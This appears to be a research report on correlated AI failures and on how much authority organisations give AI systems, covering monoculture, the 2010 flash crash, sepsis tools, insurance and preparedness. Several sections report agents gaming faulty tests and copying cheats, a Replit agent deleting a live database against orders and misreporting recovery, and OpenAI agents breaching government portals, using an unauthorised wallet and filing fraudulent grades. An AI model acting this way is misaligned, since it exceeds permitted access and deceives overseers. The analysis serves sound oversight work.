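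In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

If both firms use the same algorithm, the second to choose gets the algorithm's second choice. An independent evaluation by its own evaluator is often worth more to that firm than a slightly more accurate ranking whose top candidate is already taken. The proof requires two conditions.

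1. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is still better, on average, than the second choice in that ranking.
2. The firm that hires second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

Under these conditions, no matter how accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would be better off if neither adopted it than if both did.

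A small example uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time.

| Who uses the algorithm | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 6.21 for each |
| One firm | 6.38 for that firm, 6.14 for the other |
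| Both firms | 6.18 for each |

Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, but when both switch, they end up at 6.18 instead of 6.21, a loss of only about 0.5%. An algorithm that put the best candidate first 64% of the time would leave both firms better off, at 6.35. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a "grave risk" to overall welfare there. The shared shock is probably the bigger worry for serious harm.

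### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Organisations could try to avoid monoculture by buying from different companies, but this helps less if the companies' models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer.

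| Collection | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of those.

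The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas the ρ in the formula depends on how often they fail on the same question. Some agreement is natural because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might well choose them too. The study also predates the leading models of late 2026.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A benefits agency that used a second company's model to check the first model's refusals could therefore catch fewer errors than it expected.

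Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none.

The results differed when each firm could hire only one person and had to turn to other applicants if its favourite went elsewhere. Applicants who found work then got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, whose greater accuracy made up for their greater similarity. So correlated judgments are bad for some people and good for others, at least in a job market where every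 job gets filled anyway.

More recent experiments test agents, which take a series of actions with little human input. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of nine agents choose between two resources, A and B. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. With one model, 160 of 216 choices were A when the number was shared, and 158 were when the numbers differed. But the different numbers led to a mix of choices within each group, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job. Groups with a shared number completed fewer jobs. This matches the formula, since the results differed greatly while the average barely changed.

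People's reactions may vary more than AI agents' do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given the same traffic warning tended to move in the same direction, while people's reactions varied enough to keep traffic close to balanced across the roads.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems failing together lasted less than half an hour. Traders in US markets were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe, and there were few buyers by mid-afternoon. The main events began in the market for E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index.

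| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading programs that had bought some of the contracts began to sell as well, and the price fell about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth, and the price fell another 1.7% |
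| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Many automated traders withdrew from the share market, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some as low as a penny |
| About 3:00 | Most shares were back near their normal prices |

The fund's program followed a simple rule. US regulators found that it sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. When high-speed programs started passing contracts to one another, volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, although there were no more real buyers than before. Late price data may have made the crash worse. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange published prices for 1,665 securities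 at least 5 to 20 seconds late, according to ForexLive (2010).

In their joint report, the regulators treated the large sale as the trigger. Chilton (2010), one of the futures regulator's commissioners, stressed in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Later events support that view. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year.

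Different firms had written these programs, which did not share a model, but they failed together because they reacted to the same prices and to one another. Buying from different suppliers would not have prevented the failure. None of the programs was intelligent, so the case also supports the view that simple systems can do large damage when people give them enough authority.

The 2010 crash also shows why such damage may not last. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, though a missile strike or a dose of medicine can't be cancelled afterward. Regulators then moved quickly, publishing preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). On June 10, five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved new circuit breakers, which paused trading in a large company's shares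 for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Circuit breakers for the whole market had existed since the crash of 1987, but the fall in 2010 did not trigger them.

Pausing trading can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth.

### Agents that copy one another

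Agents can influence one another more directly than trading programs do, because they can read each other's work and messages. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from what they read. Its 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% cheated anyway, for example by writing code that detected the test and returned the expected answer. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. When it contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

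Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated, possibly because the record also showed them a method that worked when every honest attempt had failed the test. A warning from an honest agent helped a lot if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed the check, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had passed.

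Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far a cheat spreads can therefore depend on the task. The model matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

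This makes ρ hard to measure in advance. Tests on single agents would suggest that Luna rarely cheats but would miss how often its copies cheat together. A company could reduce the danger by checking work with hidden tests before marking it as accepted, as Vaid recommends.

### Agents that leave the problem to someone else

Teams can also fail because each agent does its own part and none checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were told that at least 95% of cases should receive treatment, at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

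With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. But more capable models did not always have bigger gaps. In the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points.

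In the sepsis task, team members tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix a danger they had noticed. These differences statistically accounted for most of the gap in that task, but much less of the gap in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

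The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same resource. It compared one agent serving everyone with a separate agent for each person.

| What people shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% |
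| A full clinic calendar | 84% of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 71% |
| A group food order, restaurant booking or trip | Met one person's special request about twice as often as the team | |

Unless otherwise noted, the figures are for separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the result for separate Opus 5 agents to 95%, above the single agent's result. Changes that helped in one setting did not always help in another. For example, putting one agent in charge improved the use of the computing budget but hardly improved the group orders.

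### What the experiments leave out

Researchers designed all three studies to make failure easy to see. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues set goals that no team could meet, and Paliskara and colleagues made sure there was never enough of the shared resource. The results therefore show how groups can fail but don't measure how often they do. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models.

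The experiments mostly had no people watching, whereas a company whose agents left patients untreated might notice and redesign the team, or go back to using one agent. But no team of agents in the experiments ran for months, handled real money or faced a determined criminal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that real incidents have already shown that a group of agents can lack the safety properties of its members. One of its examples is GTG-1002, a hacking campaign whose attackers split their work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

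### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the dates and causes of failures that hit one large organisation after another between November 11 and 17, 2026. It is easy to see a correlation between failures this close together, but there may be none.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
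|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other office software worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States, for more than four hours | A fault in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | App Store and music service | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | A classified internal network | Went down during maintenance |

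Many people suspected an attack or a common cause. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Nobody seems to know how many outages to expect in an ordinary week. After the first few made headlines, journalists also had more reason to report smaller ones, such as trouble signing in to Marriott's website.

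AI played an indirect part in at least one case. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites around the world, and organisations rushed to install repairs. The director of national intelligence said some systems did not restart properly afterwards, including the National Security Agency's. AI could plausibly cause correlated failures this way without failing itself, because a flaw in widely used software gives thousands of organisations a reason to change their systems in the same week. They could stagger the repairs, but those that waited would be exposed to attack for longer. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that the government planned to ask companies for more information about big repairs before they install them.

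Microsoft's outage was a correlated failure even if it had no connection to the others, because one defect stopped work at many organisations that used the same supplier.

### Why insurers worry about AI

Insurers depend on their clients not all having accidents at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, $25 million in premiums and reserves will almost certainly be enough. If their correlation is 0.3, as in the earlier example with a shared fault, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe about $307 million in one year.

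Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a factory's AI inspection system that passes a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Many insurance policies have no terms about AI, so they may cover such losses even though insurers didn't account for them when setting premiums. Lyons compares this with losses from hacking, which ordinary policies also covered by accident until insurers excluded them and sold separate cover.

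In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard policy wording for US insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" a system that can create content or responses. Lyons expects disputes over what such wording includes. His own inspection system may cause one, since a court would have to decide whether passing or rejecting a product counts as a "response". Robodebt's averaging formula would almost certainly fall outside the exclusion, because it did not learn from data.

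The exclusions are weak evidence about how likely a mass failure is. Insurers have few past losses from which to price the risk, and that alone gives them a reason to avoid it. Insurers have also made different choices about excluding AI, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

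An insurance exclusion gives a business a reason to be more careful, because it would have to pay for the damage itself. But if the same fault bankrupts many uninsured businesses at once, the people they harmed may get nothing.

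## Do organisations withhold power until a system has earned it?

A fault shared by a thousand AI systems does little damage if nobody has trusted them with anything important. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations mostly require a system to work reliably in less critical jobs long before they let it make consequential decisions. A system without common sense would therefore fail while little was at stake.

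Their main evidence is a list they compiled of about 50 uses of predictive models, most of which rely on decades-old statistical methods. None uses transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots. They infer that organisations adopt new methods very slowly in high-stakes work, largely because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

This shows that organisations are slow to adopt new methods, but not that they are careful about how much power they give to old ones. Robodebt relied on averaging, one of the oldest methods in statistics, and the Australian government used it against hundreds of thousands of people after its own lawyers had raised doubts.

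Self-driving cars support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself in a few hours, but a car has to learn on real roads. Developers could therefore expand their tests only gradually, and the process took more than two decades. They also think the market rewarded caution. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

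Four companies are too few to prove that safety is good for business, and the fourth, Tesla, is aggressive and still operating. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. But Uber and Cruise had few self-driving cars on the road, and regulators could stop them, so a dangerous design could not injure thousands of people before anyone reacted.

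### Adoption without permission

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how fast adoption happens. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a prediction tool had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can now get a second opinion by opening a chatbot.

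The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. A doctor in the group says he and a growing number of colleagues type in treatment plans and ask whether they have missed anything. The group also suggests that an AI model may have supplied the formula for the US tariffs of April 2025, because four popular models recommended the same one. The government denies this, and the models may have agreed only because the formula is an obvious one.

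These surveys measure how many people use AI, not how much authority they give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check her plan still decides what to prescribe, and someone who asked one question last year may also count as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly interested in decisions that an institution formally hands to software, so both sides could be right about what they are counting.

Still, informal use is a problem for the idea that systems have to earn their power. If a hospital doesn't know that its doctors consult a chatbot, it can't test the chatbot for that job or limit what they use it for. The chatbot's influence then depends on how often each doctor follows its advice, which nobody records.

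### Epic's sepsis predictor

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's sepsis tool to explain why organisations are wary of complex models. But hundreds of US hospitals were already using the tool by the time outsiders showed how badly it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the tool against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The tool had calculated a risk score every 15 minutes. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the tool missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It gave 6,971 patients a score high enough for an alert, but only about one in eight of them had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of those who did. The tool identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one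 for every 38 patients flagged.

Another measure is how often the tool would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A coin toss would get this right half the time, and Epic's tool got it right 63% of the time. Results from other outside tests ranged from 47% to 83% (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Epic's results also differed from the Michigan ones partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to identify sepsis, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis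 prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

Because the results varied so much, each hospital needed to test the tool on its own patients. Hospitals commonly install such tools without this testing, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

Epic released a second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Six months later, Wong, Currey and colleagues published the first independent test of it across several health systems. The new version was clearly better than the original. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, up from 7% to 14%. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original four years after the Michigan results.

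The original version was also a form of logistic regression, one of the simple techniques that Narayanan and Kapoor say organisations rely on. The more complex second version outperformed it at all four health systems. The use of antibiotic prescriptions as an input therefore explains the failure better than complexity does, and that input can distort a simple model's predictions just as easily.

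Hospitals seem to have chosen the tool carelessly, but to have been fairly careful about what it could do by itself. It could alert a doctor, but hospitals withheld the power to prescribe, so a doctor might still notice a case it missed. The harm came mostly from wasted attention and perhaps from false reassurance.

### How much a trial can prove

Suppose the benefits agency is more careful than those hospitals and first tries its model on 300 claims, and the model makes no serious mistakes. A model that wrongly stops 1% of payments would still pass this trial about 5% of the time, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

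| Claims in the trial, with no errors | Error rate that the trial can't rule out | Wrong decisions in a million claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A trial of 3,000 claims is feasible for the agency and well worth doing. But the calculation assumes that the trial claims resemble the later ones. Success at drafting letters would reveal very little about how well the model handles a blurred wage slip. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved in long conversations because its developers apparently had not expected anyone to have them.

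### How much authority people give agents

Agents make this more pressing because they act as well as advise. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

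This looks a lot like earned trust. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so many had apparently switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. But people who had a bad experience may have stopped using the agent, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group. Each user also decided how much freedom to give the agent, without any regulator or test.

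In a wider sample of actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% and that 0.8%, or 8,000 in every million, were irreversible.

One of the best-known accidents happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had wrongly reported that it could not be restored.

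This accident happened almost entirely because the agent had access to the live data. Deleting a database takes one command, so a much weaker system could have done it with the same access, and even a much stronger one would have needed that access. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Engineers had recommended that separation for decades, but Replit adopted it only after selling an agent to the public.

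### OpenAI's 19 cases

The OpenAI cases involve much more capable systems. In September 2026, the company announced a voluntary scheme for disclosing when its models act against its intentions (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). By October 16 it had published 19 cases (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI often discovered them months later.

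In some of these cases, the agents got around controls meant to keep them out of other people's systems. To tell whether access or capability was responsible, it helps to ask whether a weaker model with the same access would have done the same, and whether the same model would have done it with less access.

| What the agent did | Access or capability? |
|---|---|
| Downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request | Both. It needed the live internet, and a less skilled or persistent model would probably have given up. |
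| Breached an Australian Medicare data portal while researching medical spending | Both, for the same reasons |
| Paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it | Mostly access, since the wallet's details were public, though it had to find and use them |
| Accessed and changed live internal systems while looking up public data | Probably both |
| Tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found while grading another model | Mostly access, because OpenAI had made it the grader |

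In August, OpenAI (2026) gave a similar explanation for two earlier incidents in tests by outside partners. It attributed them to how the partners had set up the tests, combined with the growing abilities of its models.

Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that OpenAI was testing or training many of these agents, which is when they would expect flaws to appear. But the tests ran on the live internet, where an agent could reach a real government website or spend real money. Like Replit, OpenAI restricted access after the damage, by blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

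The grading also failed, because an automated grader marked some of the answers from the hospital-data run as correct and others as incorrect, without consistently flagging how the agent had got the data. If a system can pass a trial by cheating, passing doesn't show that it has earned more power. And if training rewards such answers, the agent becomes more likely to cheat again. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks rewards for cheating may also explain why OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, an incident that came to light in July.

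A better trial could have caught at least some of this. In OpenAI's later test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went outside its permitted scope almost half the time when run without its usual safeguards. A model from the same family made the cryptocurrency payment. OpenAI could have learned how the model behaved on such tasks before connecting it to anything real.

Nobody can calculate from the 19 cases how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and may have missed others. Other companies may also have similar undisclosed cases.

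### The Medicare breach

The Medicare case shows how long a failure can go unnoticed, even at a company that watches its models closely. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then breached a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
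| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed an address that the government uses for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff noticed the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirmed that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

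OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. The prime minister said the company took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). But the government then took nine days to tell its own leaders, including four days after it had confirmed the flaw.

The agent had retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or deleted anything, so the direct harm was probably small. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the owners of their paperclip-stealing robot to shut it down at once, but the owners can do that only if somebody notices the theft. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice this incident, and an agent with worse aims or better access could have done much more harm in that time.

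### Military use

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, while the AI Futures Project considers the military one of the three most important adopters, along with governments and AI companies. It points to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. It says it doesn't know the details, and the existence of a contract doesn't show how much authority the department has given a model.

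One military system reportedly had to pass a test before it was widely used. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 interviewed six intelligence officers and reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a few hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. Officers then spent as little as 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts consult.

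If the officers' account is right, the error rate implies that the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army knew the rate and accepted it. So even an organisation that tests a system first may set a very low standard when the system's mistakes harm other people.

Sometimes the developer wants to withhold power. In its dispute with the US government in early 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought the models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, though it said it had no plans for such weapons.

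No government is known to have let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but researchers have simulated such decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

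| Model | Games with tactical nuclear strikes or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Eight of the options involved conceding something, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. All-out war was rarer than the last column may suggest. It happened three times, and in two of those, both involving GPT-5.2, a rule that simulated accidents had replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one. (In both cases the model had already chosen a serious nuclear escalation.)

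GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline, but in every game with one. A defence ministry that had tested it only in crises without a deadline before deciding whether to trust it might have concluded that it was the safest of the three models.

Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario, because only some scenarios had deadlines. With just 21 games, a few unusual ones could change the percentages a lot. The models were playing a game that one side had to win, and no people played it for comparison. Payne does cite an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but those models were very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. The results are a good reason not to give such models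 control of weapons, but they can't show how likely a government is to do so.

### Which sectors wait for proof

The evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account in some sectors and the AI Futures Project's in others.

| Use | Who can refuse permission | Better account |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and aircraft | Regulators that can withdraw a licence | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Hospital prediction tools | Mainly each hospital | Mixed, since hospitals installed a tool before testing it but did not let it prescribe |
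| Chatbots that professionals consult on their own | Often nobody | AI Futures Project |
| Coding and research agents | The user or the AI company | AI Futures Project |
| Benefit decisions | The agency that wants the savings | Neither, since agencies used old methods but gave them power without proof |
| Weapons | Governments, mostly in secret | Too little public evidence |

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a good explanation for much of this pattern. They argue that companies neglect safety when other people bear the consequences of accidents, and that regulation works by making the company bear them. A carmaker whose cars hit pedestrians can lose its licence and its customers, but a benefits agency keeps its claimants however it treats them, because they have nowhere else to apply.

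In 2025, they wrote that they had not yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and called the adoption rate a key thing to watch. Agents that can change live databases and reach government websites are probably the clearest exception so far. Their makers gave them that access quickly because it made them more useful and no regulator had to approve it first.

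## Does advance preparation work, and what is in place?

Regulators mostly learned about those agents' mistakes afterwards. More preparation might have helped. Governments have only recently begun to prepare for AI, though, so most of the evidence on whether preparation works comes from other fields. Two well-studied cases are the year 2000 computer problem, which did little damage, and covid-19, which killed millions of people, many of them in countries with detailed pandemic plans.

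### The year 2000 problem

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. A program that calculated age by subtracting the birth year from the current year would make someone born in 1965 34 years old in 1999 and minus 65 in 2000. Engineers knew what the fault was and exactly when it would occur, which is unusual for a possible disaster. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem.

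Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. A US Senate committee concluded the next month that the work to fix the Y2K bug had averted a crisis. The economist John Quiggin disagreed in a 2005 review, pointing out that countries and small businesses that had done much less also had few serious failures. He argued that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

This is a good argument against some of the spending, but the comparison is too favorable to the countries that did little. Many of them relied less on old computers, and they could install software that international suppliers had already corrected for other customers.

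Tests also suggest that some failures would have been serious. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to the end of 1999, the security system locked everyone in and the time clocks stopped working. Some faults went unfixed. From January to May 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and so underestimated their babies' risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women got wrong results before staff found the cause.

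Repairing the systems that people depended on was almost certainly worthwhile. Nobody knows how much of the rest was.

### Pandemic plans before 2020

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well they had prepared for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Both later had far more covid-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked below them.

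A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death. Trust was a better predictor, since countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. A 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues in *BMJ Global Health* corrected for unreported deaths and the age of each population, and did find fewer excess deaths in countries with higher scores, though the United States was still an exception. The scores may have measured something useful, but they did not show whether a government would use the capacity it had.

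Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011, assumed the disease would be influenza, and concentrated on coping with the virus rather than stopping its spread. Officials had rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016, but by June 2020 they had completed only 8 of the 22 recommendations from that exercise.

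After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. It authorised its first covid-19 test on February 4, 2020. By the end of March 2021, covid-19 had killed about 33 people per million in South Korea and nearly 1,700 per million in the United States. Testing can't explain the whole gap, because the countries also differed in mask-wearing, contact tracing and much else.

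The South Korean law would have worked for many viruses, which supports building general capacity over writing detailed plans. But South Korea passed it only after people had died, so opponents of early rules could cite it too.

### Why a quiet decade proves little

The harm that successful preparation prevents never happens, so it can't be counted. Suppose a power grid without effective defences has a 5% chance each year of suffering a successful attack. It has a 60% chance of getting through ten years unharmed (0.95 to the power of 10). If a government adds defences that halve the yearly risk, that chance rises to 78%. A decade without a successful attack is therefore only 1.3 times as likely with good defences as with useless ones, so it is weak evidence that the defences work.

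Failures are easier to interpret, but they can also mislead. One successful attack would not show that the defences were useless, because even if they had halved the yearly risk, the country would still have a 22% chance of at least one successful attack in ten years.

Better evidence comes from drills, near misses, and comparisons with places that did not prepare. Chrysler learned more from one test than it could have from years without an accident. The calculation behind the case for preparation included *e*, the share of the damage that preparation averts, which was high for the repaired computers and much lower for Britain's flu plan. A drill is one of the few ways to estimate *e* before a disaster.

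### What is law and what is only promised

By December 2026, governments and companies had announced a great many measures for advanced AI, but few of them were legally binding.

| Type | Law | Voluntary or promised | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | California's SB 53; incident reports to the EU | Outside audits; METR staff inside Anthropic | Evaluators inside every leading company; near-miss reports in Britain |
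| **Capacity** | The European Commission's power to evaluate models | US agreements to test models before release | A US Senate bill on evaluation tools |
| **Defences and response plans** | None aimed mainly at AI | Britain's use of AI to find software flaws; work on a response to agent incidents | Stronger protection for British hospitals and utilities |
| **Powers to restrict** | The Commission's power to limit a model's access to the market | Anthropic's 14-day wait | A US power to block training; a ban on superintelligence |

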